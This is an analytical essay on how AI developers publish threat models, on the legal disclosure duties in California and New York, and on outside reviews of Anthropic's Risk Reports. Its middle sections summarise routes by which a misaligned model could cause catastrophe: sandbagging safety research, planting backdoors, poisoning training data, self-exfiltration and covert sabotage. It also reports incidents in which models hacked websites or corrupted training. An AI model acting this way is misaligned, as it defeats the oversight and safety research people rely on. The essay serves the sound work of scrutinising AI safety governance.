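A system card comes out with a new model and has to connect the threat to evidence about that model. The system card for Astra, for example, describes possible cyber catastrophes much more fully than OpenAI's framework does.

A developer may also make commitments at a model's launch that its framework doesn't contain. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the entry-level research threshold.

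Anthropic's Risk Reports, such as the one from August 2026, are a better place than system cards to explain how a company chooses which threats to consider. A system card deals with one model, while the Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. The reports come out every three to six months.

A developer can also explain a threat when it introduces new safeguards, as Anthropic did in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic withheld its specific threat models for weapons to avoid making misuse more likely. It did say that in all of them, making the weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently involves at least one step where people get stuck. Experts Anthropic consulted thought a model would help mostly through repeated conversations over a long period.

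Anthropic did not design its safeguards to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks because an attacker would need one that kept working throughout a long project. Among other things, Anthropic was unsure how long an attacker would need access to the model and how many potential attackers there are, both of which are important for judging the threshold.

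Anthropic was more open about how someone might steal the model. It described six kinds of attack, including infecting employees' laptops, compromising software the company relies on, and coercing staff. Professional thieves already know these methods, so listing them revealed little.

### Blog posts and research papers

Google publishes some of the reasoning behind its threat models in blog posts. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the critical capability level for harmful manipulation builds on Google's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people. To learn how this manipulation works, a reader has to go from the framework to the post and then to the research.

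The post also explains why Google began to treat models that are very good at AI research as a possible source of misalignment risk. Such a model might take actions nobody directed, and developers would probably use it to build and deploy other AI systems. Google therefore extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of these models.

A company can change a blog post more easily than a numbered policy. Google dated this post September 2025, then added a passage in April 2026 to announce version 3.1 of the framework. Google marked the update clearly but explained it very briefly. Flynn and colleagues introduce the tracked capability levels, a new tier of thresholds, by saying that these levels will help Google spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

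### The changelog entry for version 2.2

One of the clearest statements of Anthropic's threat models in 2025 was in the changelog at the end of its policy, in an entry explaining a change to a footnote.

The footnote listed the insiders that the ASL-3 Security Standard did not cover. Before version 2.2, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

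Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, which made the word slightly misleading. The term covered anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. An employee with neither kind of access counted as a basic insider, even if they were a highly skilled hacker.

Anthropic used its threat models to justify the exclusion. For weapons, it feared "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", which it considered more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. For AI research, it feared sabotage by the AI itself. Neither concern was obvious from the thresholds. The weapons threshold described the attackers' skill and the help they got, but not how many attackers Anthropic was worried about. The research threshold described a model that could do a junior researcher's job, which doesn't suggest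 sabotage. On its policy updates page, Anthropic called the change a minor revision and referred readers to the changelog for details.

The policy's main text gave a different reason for excluding some other attackers, such as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. That reason makes sense for a state that already has weapons scientists, but not for a disgruntled engineer, so Anthropic needed a separate argument for excluding insiders.

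One weakness in the argument about weapons is that a single thief could give the model to many people by posting the weights online. To use invented numbers, if 30 employees could steal the weights and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing and posting them in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 3 per cent (1 − 0.999³⁰). If there is also a 40 per cent chance that a universal jailbreak spreads that year, theft adds less than 2 percentage points to the chance that many people get an unguarded model. But if better safeguards cut the chance of a jailbreak to 2 per cent, theft becomes the more likely route.

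Anthropic's reasoning therefore gets weaker as its defences against jailbreaks improve. Anthropic also aimed to reinforce its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, but it could not recall stolen weights.

People can make this objection only because Anthropic published its reasons. Its later changelog entries are often less informative. In the entry for version 3.3, Anthropic says it revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" but doesn't describe that threat model. The entry for version 3.0 refers readers to an announcement. The 2025 entry is still in version 3.4, although the main text no longer contains the security standard the entry explains.

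### What the law requires developers to publish or file

Developers published the documents described so far voluntarily, but they now also have legal duties. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York uses the same thresholds, and many of the requirements in the New York State Senate's text are nearly identical to California's.

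| Duty of a large developer | California, since January 2026 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds | Publish it and describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten subjects |
| Major change to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | The same |
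| New model | Publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments and their results, for instance in a system card | The same |
| Risk from internal use | File a confidential summary with the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
| Critical safety incident | Report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it | Report it within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
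| Registration | Not required | File a statement of ownership and contacts, and renew it at least every two years |

Neither law explicitly requires a developer to publish a pathway from a capability to a harm. California's law requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds, but a developer could perhaps comply by describing how it consulted experts, without saying what they concluded. The words "in detail" in New York's law might require more, but nobody has tested them yet.

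New York may also require more later, because a new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting and publication requirements, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration for large developers, and that on 17 November the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act.

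Both states allow developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted text for five years. These rules apply only to text that a developer removes, so they don't require it to explain why a short summary never mentioned a pathway.

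The public will see very little of the summaries developers file about internal use, because both states exempt them from public records laws. Misaligned AI and automated research are likely to become dangerous inside AI companies first, so officials may learn the most about the threats that are hardest for outsiders to study.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. OpenAI published an account of its models' break-in at Hugging Face, but it may not have been required to. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. Under either state's definition, the break-in would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

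The EU's *Code of Practice* is a guide to showing compliance with the AI Act, although following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that follows the Code sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, with its analysis of the risks and its reasons for accepting them. The public gets at most a summary, so a developer's best account of a pathway to harm may be in a report that only the AI Office has read.

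Developers can base their EU frameworks on an example that METR (2025) drafted for a hypothetical company. The example is based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter and includes sample wording and sections to fill in. A template makes it easier to comply, but a company that follows one closely may reveal little about its own threat modelling.

### Two frameworks from the same company

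Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded to these laws by writing a second framework. Anthropic outlined its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail such plans. OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. This document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's law and as the public summary of its fuller framework under the EU Code.

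The two companies list different harms in their legal compliance frameworks than in their voluntary ones. For Anthropic's compliance framework, the table uses the list from Anthropic's announcement of the document.

| Harm | OpenAI, voluntary | OpenAI, compliance | Anthropic, voluntary | Anthropic, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked Category | Three tiers | No threshold | Listed |
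| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked Category | Three tiers | Two thresholds | Listed |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Research Category | Listed, but not in the upper two tiers | No threshold | Listed |
| Harmful manipulation | Not included | Listed, without tiers | No threshold | Not listed |
| Loss of control and sabotage | Several Research Categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | One threshold | Listed |
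| Automated AI research | Tracked Category | A possible cause of loss of control | One threshold | Not listed separately |

Anthropic's compliance framework and voluntary policy differ most on cyberattacks. Two months after announcing the compliance framework, which covered them, Anthropic removed cyber operations from the voluntary policy, along with radiological and nuclear weapons. It may have decided that the compliance framework was enough for these harms. Anthropic writes that it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and not expand it "to address every obligation we face", but it has not given this as the reason for the removals.

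In the same December announcement, Anthropic described the federal law it would like Congress to pass. It named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and misaligned AI as risks, but not cyberattacks. The list was illustrative, so the omission doesn't prove that Anthropic considered cyberattacks less important, but it does show that a company's list of harms can vary between documents.

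OpenAI says the four categories in its compliance framework come from its own risk assessment, which takes legal requirements into account. The EU Code specifies the same four, and part of OpenAI's definition of loss of control closely follows California's law, including the law's list of crimes. The categories are therefore weak evidence of which harms OpenAI would have chosen on its own.

In some places the compliance framework is more informative than the voluntary Preparedness Framework. Its second tier for cyberattacks repeats most of the Preparedness Framework's High threshold but also specifies that the model must give substantial help to "small organizations". The first tier describes models that fall short of this, which the Preparedness Framework has not done since OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels. A model can give "material technical assistance" to an attack in progress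 and still be in the first tier, as long as the attack uses known methods.

Having two documents also affects which promises are legally enforceable. New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework in New York, as it has in California, the fines probably won't apply to promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the promise to halt development of a Critical model.

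The duty to justify changes probably has the same limit. In its December announcement, Anthropic praised California's law for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their safety practices as models improved or competition increased. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy and explained why. The law might not have required that explanation, because Anthropic had named the other document as its compliance framework.

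There is a reasonable case for keeping the documents separate, because a company that could be fined for missing any goal in its safety policy would probably set easier goals. Anthropic says its voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. Both states still prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, including in voluntary documents, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

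### Which document to read

The table shows where five developers put each part of their threat models. Meta puts more of its threat model in its framework than the others do, because the framework's outcome-led format requires listing threat scenarios there.

| Developer | Where it states the threats | Where it gives the pathways | Where it gives the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy; Frontier Compliance Framework for cyberattacks and for radiological and nuclear weapons | Risk Reports; in outline, the 2025 report on ASL-3 protections and the policy's changelog | System cards and Risk Reports |
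| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework; Frontier Governance Framework for manipulation | System cards and reports on incidents | System cards and reports on incidents |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Safety reports on models, such as the one for Gemini 4 Argon | The same safety reports; separate research on manipulation |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Threat scenarios in the framework; bottlenecks in its safety reports on models | Safety reports on models |
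| xAI | Framework of June 2026 | For biological weapons, the framework of August 2025; the current one omits the steps | Model cards |

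## How much of each pathway is published, and how outsiders have graded it

A published threat model can range from the name of a harm to a chapter with evidence for each step. The waterworks attack shows what readers gain as a developer adds detail.

| Grade | What the developer publishes | The waterworks attack at this grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The name of the harm | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
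| 2 | The actor and the outcome | A small criminal group cuts off a city's water for a week |
| 3 | The steps between them | The group gets into the office network, crosses to the control network, writes attack code and keeps the operators out |
| 4 | Evidence or probabilities for the steps | An estimate of how often the group succeeds at each step, with and without the model |

If a developer put the group's chances (the numbers here are invented) at 50 per cent for entering the office network, 20 per cent for crossing to the control network, 10 per cent for writing the code and 40 per cent for keeping the operators out, the whole attack would have a 0.4 per cent chance of success (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.4). If a model raised the chance of writing the code to 80 per cent, that would rise to 3.2 per cent. An engineer who knows that almost nobody crosses between the two networks could replace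 the 20 per cent with 2 per cent and get 0.32 per cent, which might make the model acceptable. At grade 2, the engineer could say only that the attack sounds unlikely.

### Most frameworks stop at the actor and the outcome

Biological weapons are the fairest basis for comparison because METR's December 2025 survey lists them in some form for all twelve frameworks except Cohere's. The table below gives the wording for G42, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, as reproduced in the survey.

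| Developer's text | Wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, June 2026 | "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution" of a threat | 1 |
| G42 | "an individual with only introductory biology experience" develops a weapon | 2 |
| Magic | "a non-expert malicious actor can synthesize a viable pandemic agent" | 2 |
| Microsoft, critical level | "a low-skilled actor developing and delivering a known CBRN threat" | 2 |
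| Amazon | A non-expert can "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | 2 |
| OpenAI, High | Help for novices that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | 2 |
| Google, critical level | "low to medium resourced actors" cause extra expected harm | 2 |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "agent design, verification and validation, formulation, and dissemination" | 3, in outline |
| Meta, 2025 | A skilled group can "procure and scale up production of a high-impact biological agent" | 3 |

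Meta reaches grade 3 because it divides each outcome into things an attacker would have to achieve. For known weapons, one scenario covers small cells acquiring enough scientific and operational skill, and another covers carrying out laboratory protocols consistently. Meta's first safety report on Muse Spark comes close to grade 4 because it gives scores on tasks related to the bottlenecks. The scores measure what the model can do at a bottleneck but not how often a real attacker would get past it.

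Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons lists the stages of the work, but its threshold for known weapons gives only the actor and the outcome. A developer can also publish less detail in a later version, as xAI did when it dropped the steps of a biological attack from its 2026 framework.

OpenAI's system card for Astra is hard to place on the scale because it gives good evidence for one step, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, but leaves out most of the steps between that and the catastrophes it describes.

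The grades measure what a company publishes, which may be much less than it has written. According to its framework, OpenAI keeps a threat model for every Tracked Category, and its Safety Advisory Group approves each one. Google, Microsoft and xAI also have scenarios that they leave out of their frameworks.

### Eight routes from a misaligned model to a catastrophe

The fullest public account of a pathway is in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which is 186 pages long. It has a chapter each on misaligned AI, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The chapter on misaligned AI takes up more than 65 pages. It concerns a model with powerful access inside an organisation that tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen:

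1. The model holds back effort across safety research in general.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It hides backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.
4. It poisons the data that developers will use to train future models.
5. It copies itself out of the company and operates independently.
6. It keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company.
7. It undermines research at other well-resourced AI developers.
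8. It undermines decisions within major governments.

The list itself fits on a page. Most of the chapter is an argument that none of this is likely, and the argument is what brings the chapter to grade 4. Anthropic begins by dividing the total expected harm into three parts:

total risk = risk from the eight pathways + risk from unlisted pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

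It then divides the risk from the eight pathways by the kind of misalignment behind it. Some misalignment is already known. Of the unknown kinds, some would be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, and some would appear only in narrow conditions that tests might miss. For each kind, Anthropic considers three factors:

risk = P(the misalignment exists) × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

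For known misalignment, the first factor is high because Anthropic has seen examples, so its case depends on the other two. For unknown pervasive misalignment, its case depends mainly on the first factor. Anthropic gives four kinds of evidence that such misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, details of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It is less confident about misalignment that appears only in narrow conditions.

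Anthropic describes the factors with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". Readers can check the evidence behind each phrase, but they can't multiply the phrases together, so two readers who agree on all of them could still disagree about the overall estimate.

The first of the chapter's eight claims is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't plan or carry out sabotage without leaving evidence. Much of the later reasoning treats the absence of such evidence as a sign of safety. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

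This affects the overall estimate. Suppose a catastrophe is possible only if two safety claims are both wrong, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong (these numbers are invented). If the claims are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. But if there is an 8 per cent chance that models can hide what they do, and both claims would be wrong in that case, the chance is at least 8 per cent.

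Anthropic partly allows for such errors. Its argument implied that the risk from the eight pathways was very low, but it rated the risk as low instead because it was uncertain. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low in February.

The other two chapters are less formal and, unlike the chapter on misalignment, don't break their risks down into factors. The chapter on research covers people losing control of AI and shifts of power within or between nations, but leaves job losses to Anthropic's other work.

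### Can a list of threats be complete?

The seventh claim in the chapter is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the second term in the total, the risk from unlisted pathways, is low. The rest of the argument depends on this claim. If the listed pathways contributed 2 units of risk and the unlisted ones 10, even perfect safeguards against the listed pathways would remove only 2 of the 12 units.

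Anthropic defends the claim in about two pages, compared with nine for the claim about covert capabilities. Its defense is essentially that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to a catastrophe and found these routes. For each one, it argues that the harm is either unlikely or would probably be discovered in time for the company to prevent the worst of it.

Mowshowitz rejects the claim, although he thinks the list is useful and necessary. He says Anthropic tends to identify the clearest form of a danger, show that this form is unlikely, and conclude that the whole danger is unlikely. He also borrows an idea from machine learning, where developers test a model on held-out examples, which they did not use to build it. Anthropic developed its defences with these eight pathways in mind, so their success against those pathways is weak evidence that they would work against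 a ninth that nobody has considered.

This is a strong objection, and a longer list would not fully answer it. But a developer could roughly estimate how much it has missed by asking a separate team to write a list without seeing the first. Suppose Anthropic lists 8 pathways, an outside team lists 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The formula biologists use to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping would give a total of 16 pathways (8 × 10 ÷ 5). The teams have found 13 between them, so about three would still be missing. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to think of the most obvious pathways.

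The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that the list of eight pathways handles incidental harm badly. Mowshowitz argues that most of the harm in the events at OpenAI was incidental, because the models were pursuing their own ends and corrupted part of the training process along the way. Anthropic's definitions allow for this, since they count misalignment as harmful whether or not the model intends the harm. But several of the pathways describe a model that wants to sabotage something in particular, and Mowshowitz finds the villainy they require almost "cartoonish".

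He also doubts that Anthropic would notice something it had not anticipated. He writes that in one of the company's evaluations, its AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

Even stating what a list covers can be hard. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about the model Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Three days later, it amended two sections to clarify that they discussed only risks from failures like those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks". Early readers could have taken the conclusion to be much broader than it was.

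The August report also omits a whole category of threat, since none of its three chapters is about people using models for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz understands the argument that such attacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks a company has to deal with them in practice. The claim of sufficiency doesn't address this omission, because it covers only the routes by which misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe.

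### Why developers withhold the steps

Anthropic gives four reasons for redacting a Risk Report in version 3.4 of its policy:

- to comply with export controls, national security restrictions or contracts
- to protect trade secrets, training methods and other confidential business information
- to avoid publishing anything that people could exploit to cause harm
- to protect individuals' privacy

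The best reason to withhold details of a threat model is that they could help attackers, but this applies more to some threats than others. A terrorist would learn little from reading that an AI could undermine decisions within a government. But if a developer wrote that most attempts at a biological weapon fail at one particular stage, a well-funded group would know where to spend its money. Even a probability published without further detail could help such a group. This may be why Anthropic's most detailed published threat model is about misaligned AI.

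The risk of helping attackers doesn't explain why so many frameworks stop at grade 2. Anthropic and Meta both outline the stages in making a weapon without including anything an attacker could follow. OpenAI and Google could probably publish something similar at little risk.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to redact, because it protects the company and not the public. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed commercially sensitive text where disclosure was "not justified by any commensurate public benefit", so it at least weighed the public's interest against its own. Its current policy permits redaction of confidential business information in general and explicitly leaves the list of reasons open-ended, though Anthropic says it aims to keep redactions to a minimum. Legal limits on disclosure are a stronger reason, but they include contracts, which a company chooses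 to sign.

Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, but warns that the justification will often be very general. The contents page of the February 2026 Risk Report lists one entry only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers of that page can't tell what the appendix was about.

If a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to share the most worrying pathways with policymakers, but it doesn't promise to publish them. The Frontier Model Forum also describes forums where developers can voluntarily share such information with each other.

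The argument against secrecy is that readers can't judge a threshold if they can't see the pathway behind it. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument in its own rules, which define a report as "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree" with its conclusions.

### Letting chosen reviewers see the full text

Anthropic addresses this by showing the full report to outside reviewers, who publish their opinion of it. The policy requires this only when a report is significantly redacted and also covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic removed nearly everything from a chapter on novel weapons, the policy would not require a review as long as no model had crossed that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time, though Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for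 the August report.

Reviewers conducting a full review must have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review and their superiors can have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. The trust has to approve the choice of reviewer.

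Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic can withhold text from them only when it must do so to obey the law or protect its legal rights, and it says that sensitivity alone is not a sufficient reason. The reviewers assess the reasoning, state their disagreements and recommend ways to reduce risk.

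The reviewers also describe in general terms what Anthropic redacted, and say whether they accept its reasons, whether it has balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text matters to any of their disagreements. A reader who can't see a pathway can then at least learn that an independent expert saw it and thought it plausible, or that a disagreement depends on redacted text.

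METR has done most of this work so far, under terms that have varied.

| Anthropic's document | What METR could see | Terms or result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, 2025 | All the redacted text | Anthropic asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The unredacted report and other material | METR reviewed two successive versions |
| Risk Report, February 2026, research section | Five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | METR published an original and an updated review |
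| Risk Report, August 2026, misalignment section | The internal report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Risk Report, August 2026, research section | The private report and extensive other data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had |

The veto is the most troubling of these terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic held this veto but made no redactions. They made minor changes in response to the company's comments but say they did not change any of their conclusions during its checks.

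A company's power to veto publication makes a published review less informative, even if the company never uses it. If a company commissioned ten reviews, four were critical, and it blocked three of those, the public would see six favourable reviews and one critical one, all unaltered. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but readers have to take that partly on trust. Under the rules for a full review, reviewers must keep certain information confidential but can otherwise publish freely, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators.

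METR's November review of the research section had better terms. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could report any removals and say whether any findings depended significantly on the removed information.

Letting chosen reviewers read unpublished material is a reasonable compromise for weapons pathways, which could be dangerous to publish in full, but it is a poorer substitute for publication when the secret is commercial. A few reviewers can miss things that a large readership would catch, and someone who distrusts both the company and the reviewers can't check the material independently. Anthropic also shows a minimally redacted version to all staff with regular clearance. This adds more readers, but employees have more to lose than outsiders by criticising it.

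### What the outside assessments found

METR's *Common Elements* survey covers the most companies. METR read twelve frameworks, looked for nine elements in each, and quoted the relevant passages. All twelve included deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updates, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Fewer gave conditions for halting work, with nine doing so for deployment and eight for development. Only seven committed to bringing out a model's full abilities in tests. Without that, a developer can easily underestimate how close a model is to a threshold.

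METR also listed the threats in each framework. Cyberattacks were the most common after biological weapons, appearing in ten frameworks, not counting Cohere's concern with malware. Six covered automated AI research. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since revised their frameworks, so several of these entries are out of date.

The survey records whether an element is present without assessing its quality, so xAI's old limit of one answer in 20 and Google's "severe scale" both count as thresholds. The survey also describes threat models as "plausible pathways", but it lists the threats each framework covers mostly as headings, such as "Cyber" or "Misalignment". A company can therefore be listed as covering a threat after publishing only the name of the harm.

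The EU's Code of Practice, which METR quotes beside the frameworks, sets a more demanding standard. Developers that sign it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, usually in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier higher than any their model has reached. A developer would struggle to show that a tier was measurable if it depended on an undefined word such as "severe".

The Future of Life Institute also wants more precision, and in its summer 2026 index it criticised the lack of quantitative thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, has defended qualitative judgements, arguing that there is little historical data on extreme AI risk.

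Both have a point, but they are partly talking about different numbers. The lack of data justifies leaving out a harm's probability, but not its size. The Forum itself gives "tens of billions of dollars" as an example of large-scale economic damage, which is more specific than anything in Google's framework.

Reviewers who examined a single argument closely have often accepted its conclusion but not its reasoning. METR did so with Anthropic's February case on automated research. Mowshowitz would also rate the overall risk from misalignment as low, but rejects the claim that the list of threats is sufficient. A correct conclusion is less reassuring when the argument for it is weak, because Anthropic will use similar arguments for more dangerous models.

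Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. Even so, he changed his mind about the value of publishing such documents, because the report revealed alarming things that Anthropic could have kept private.

Anthropic has answered some criticism by revising its work. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version that Anthropic sent it on 3 March, and published both reviews with a description of how they differed. It did the same for the research section of the February Risk Report. In both cases, METR expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public text and promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic responded. However, the second review is slightly less independent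 than the first, because METR had helped to improve the argument it was assessing.
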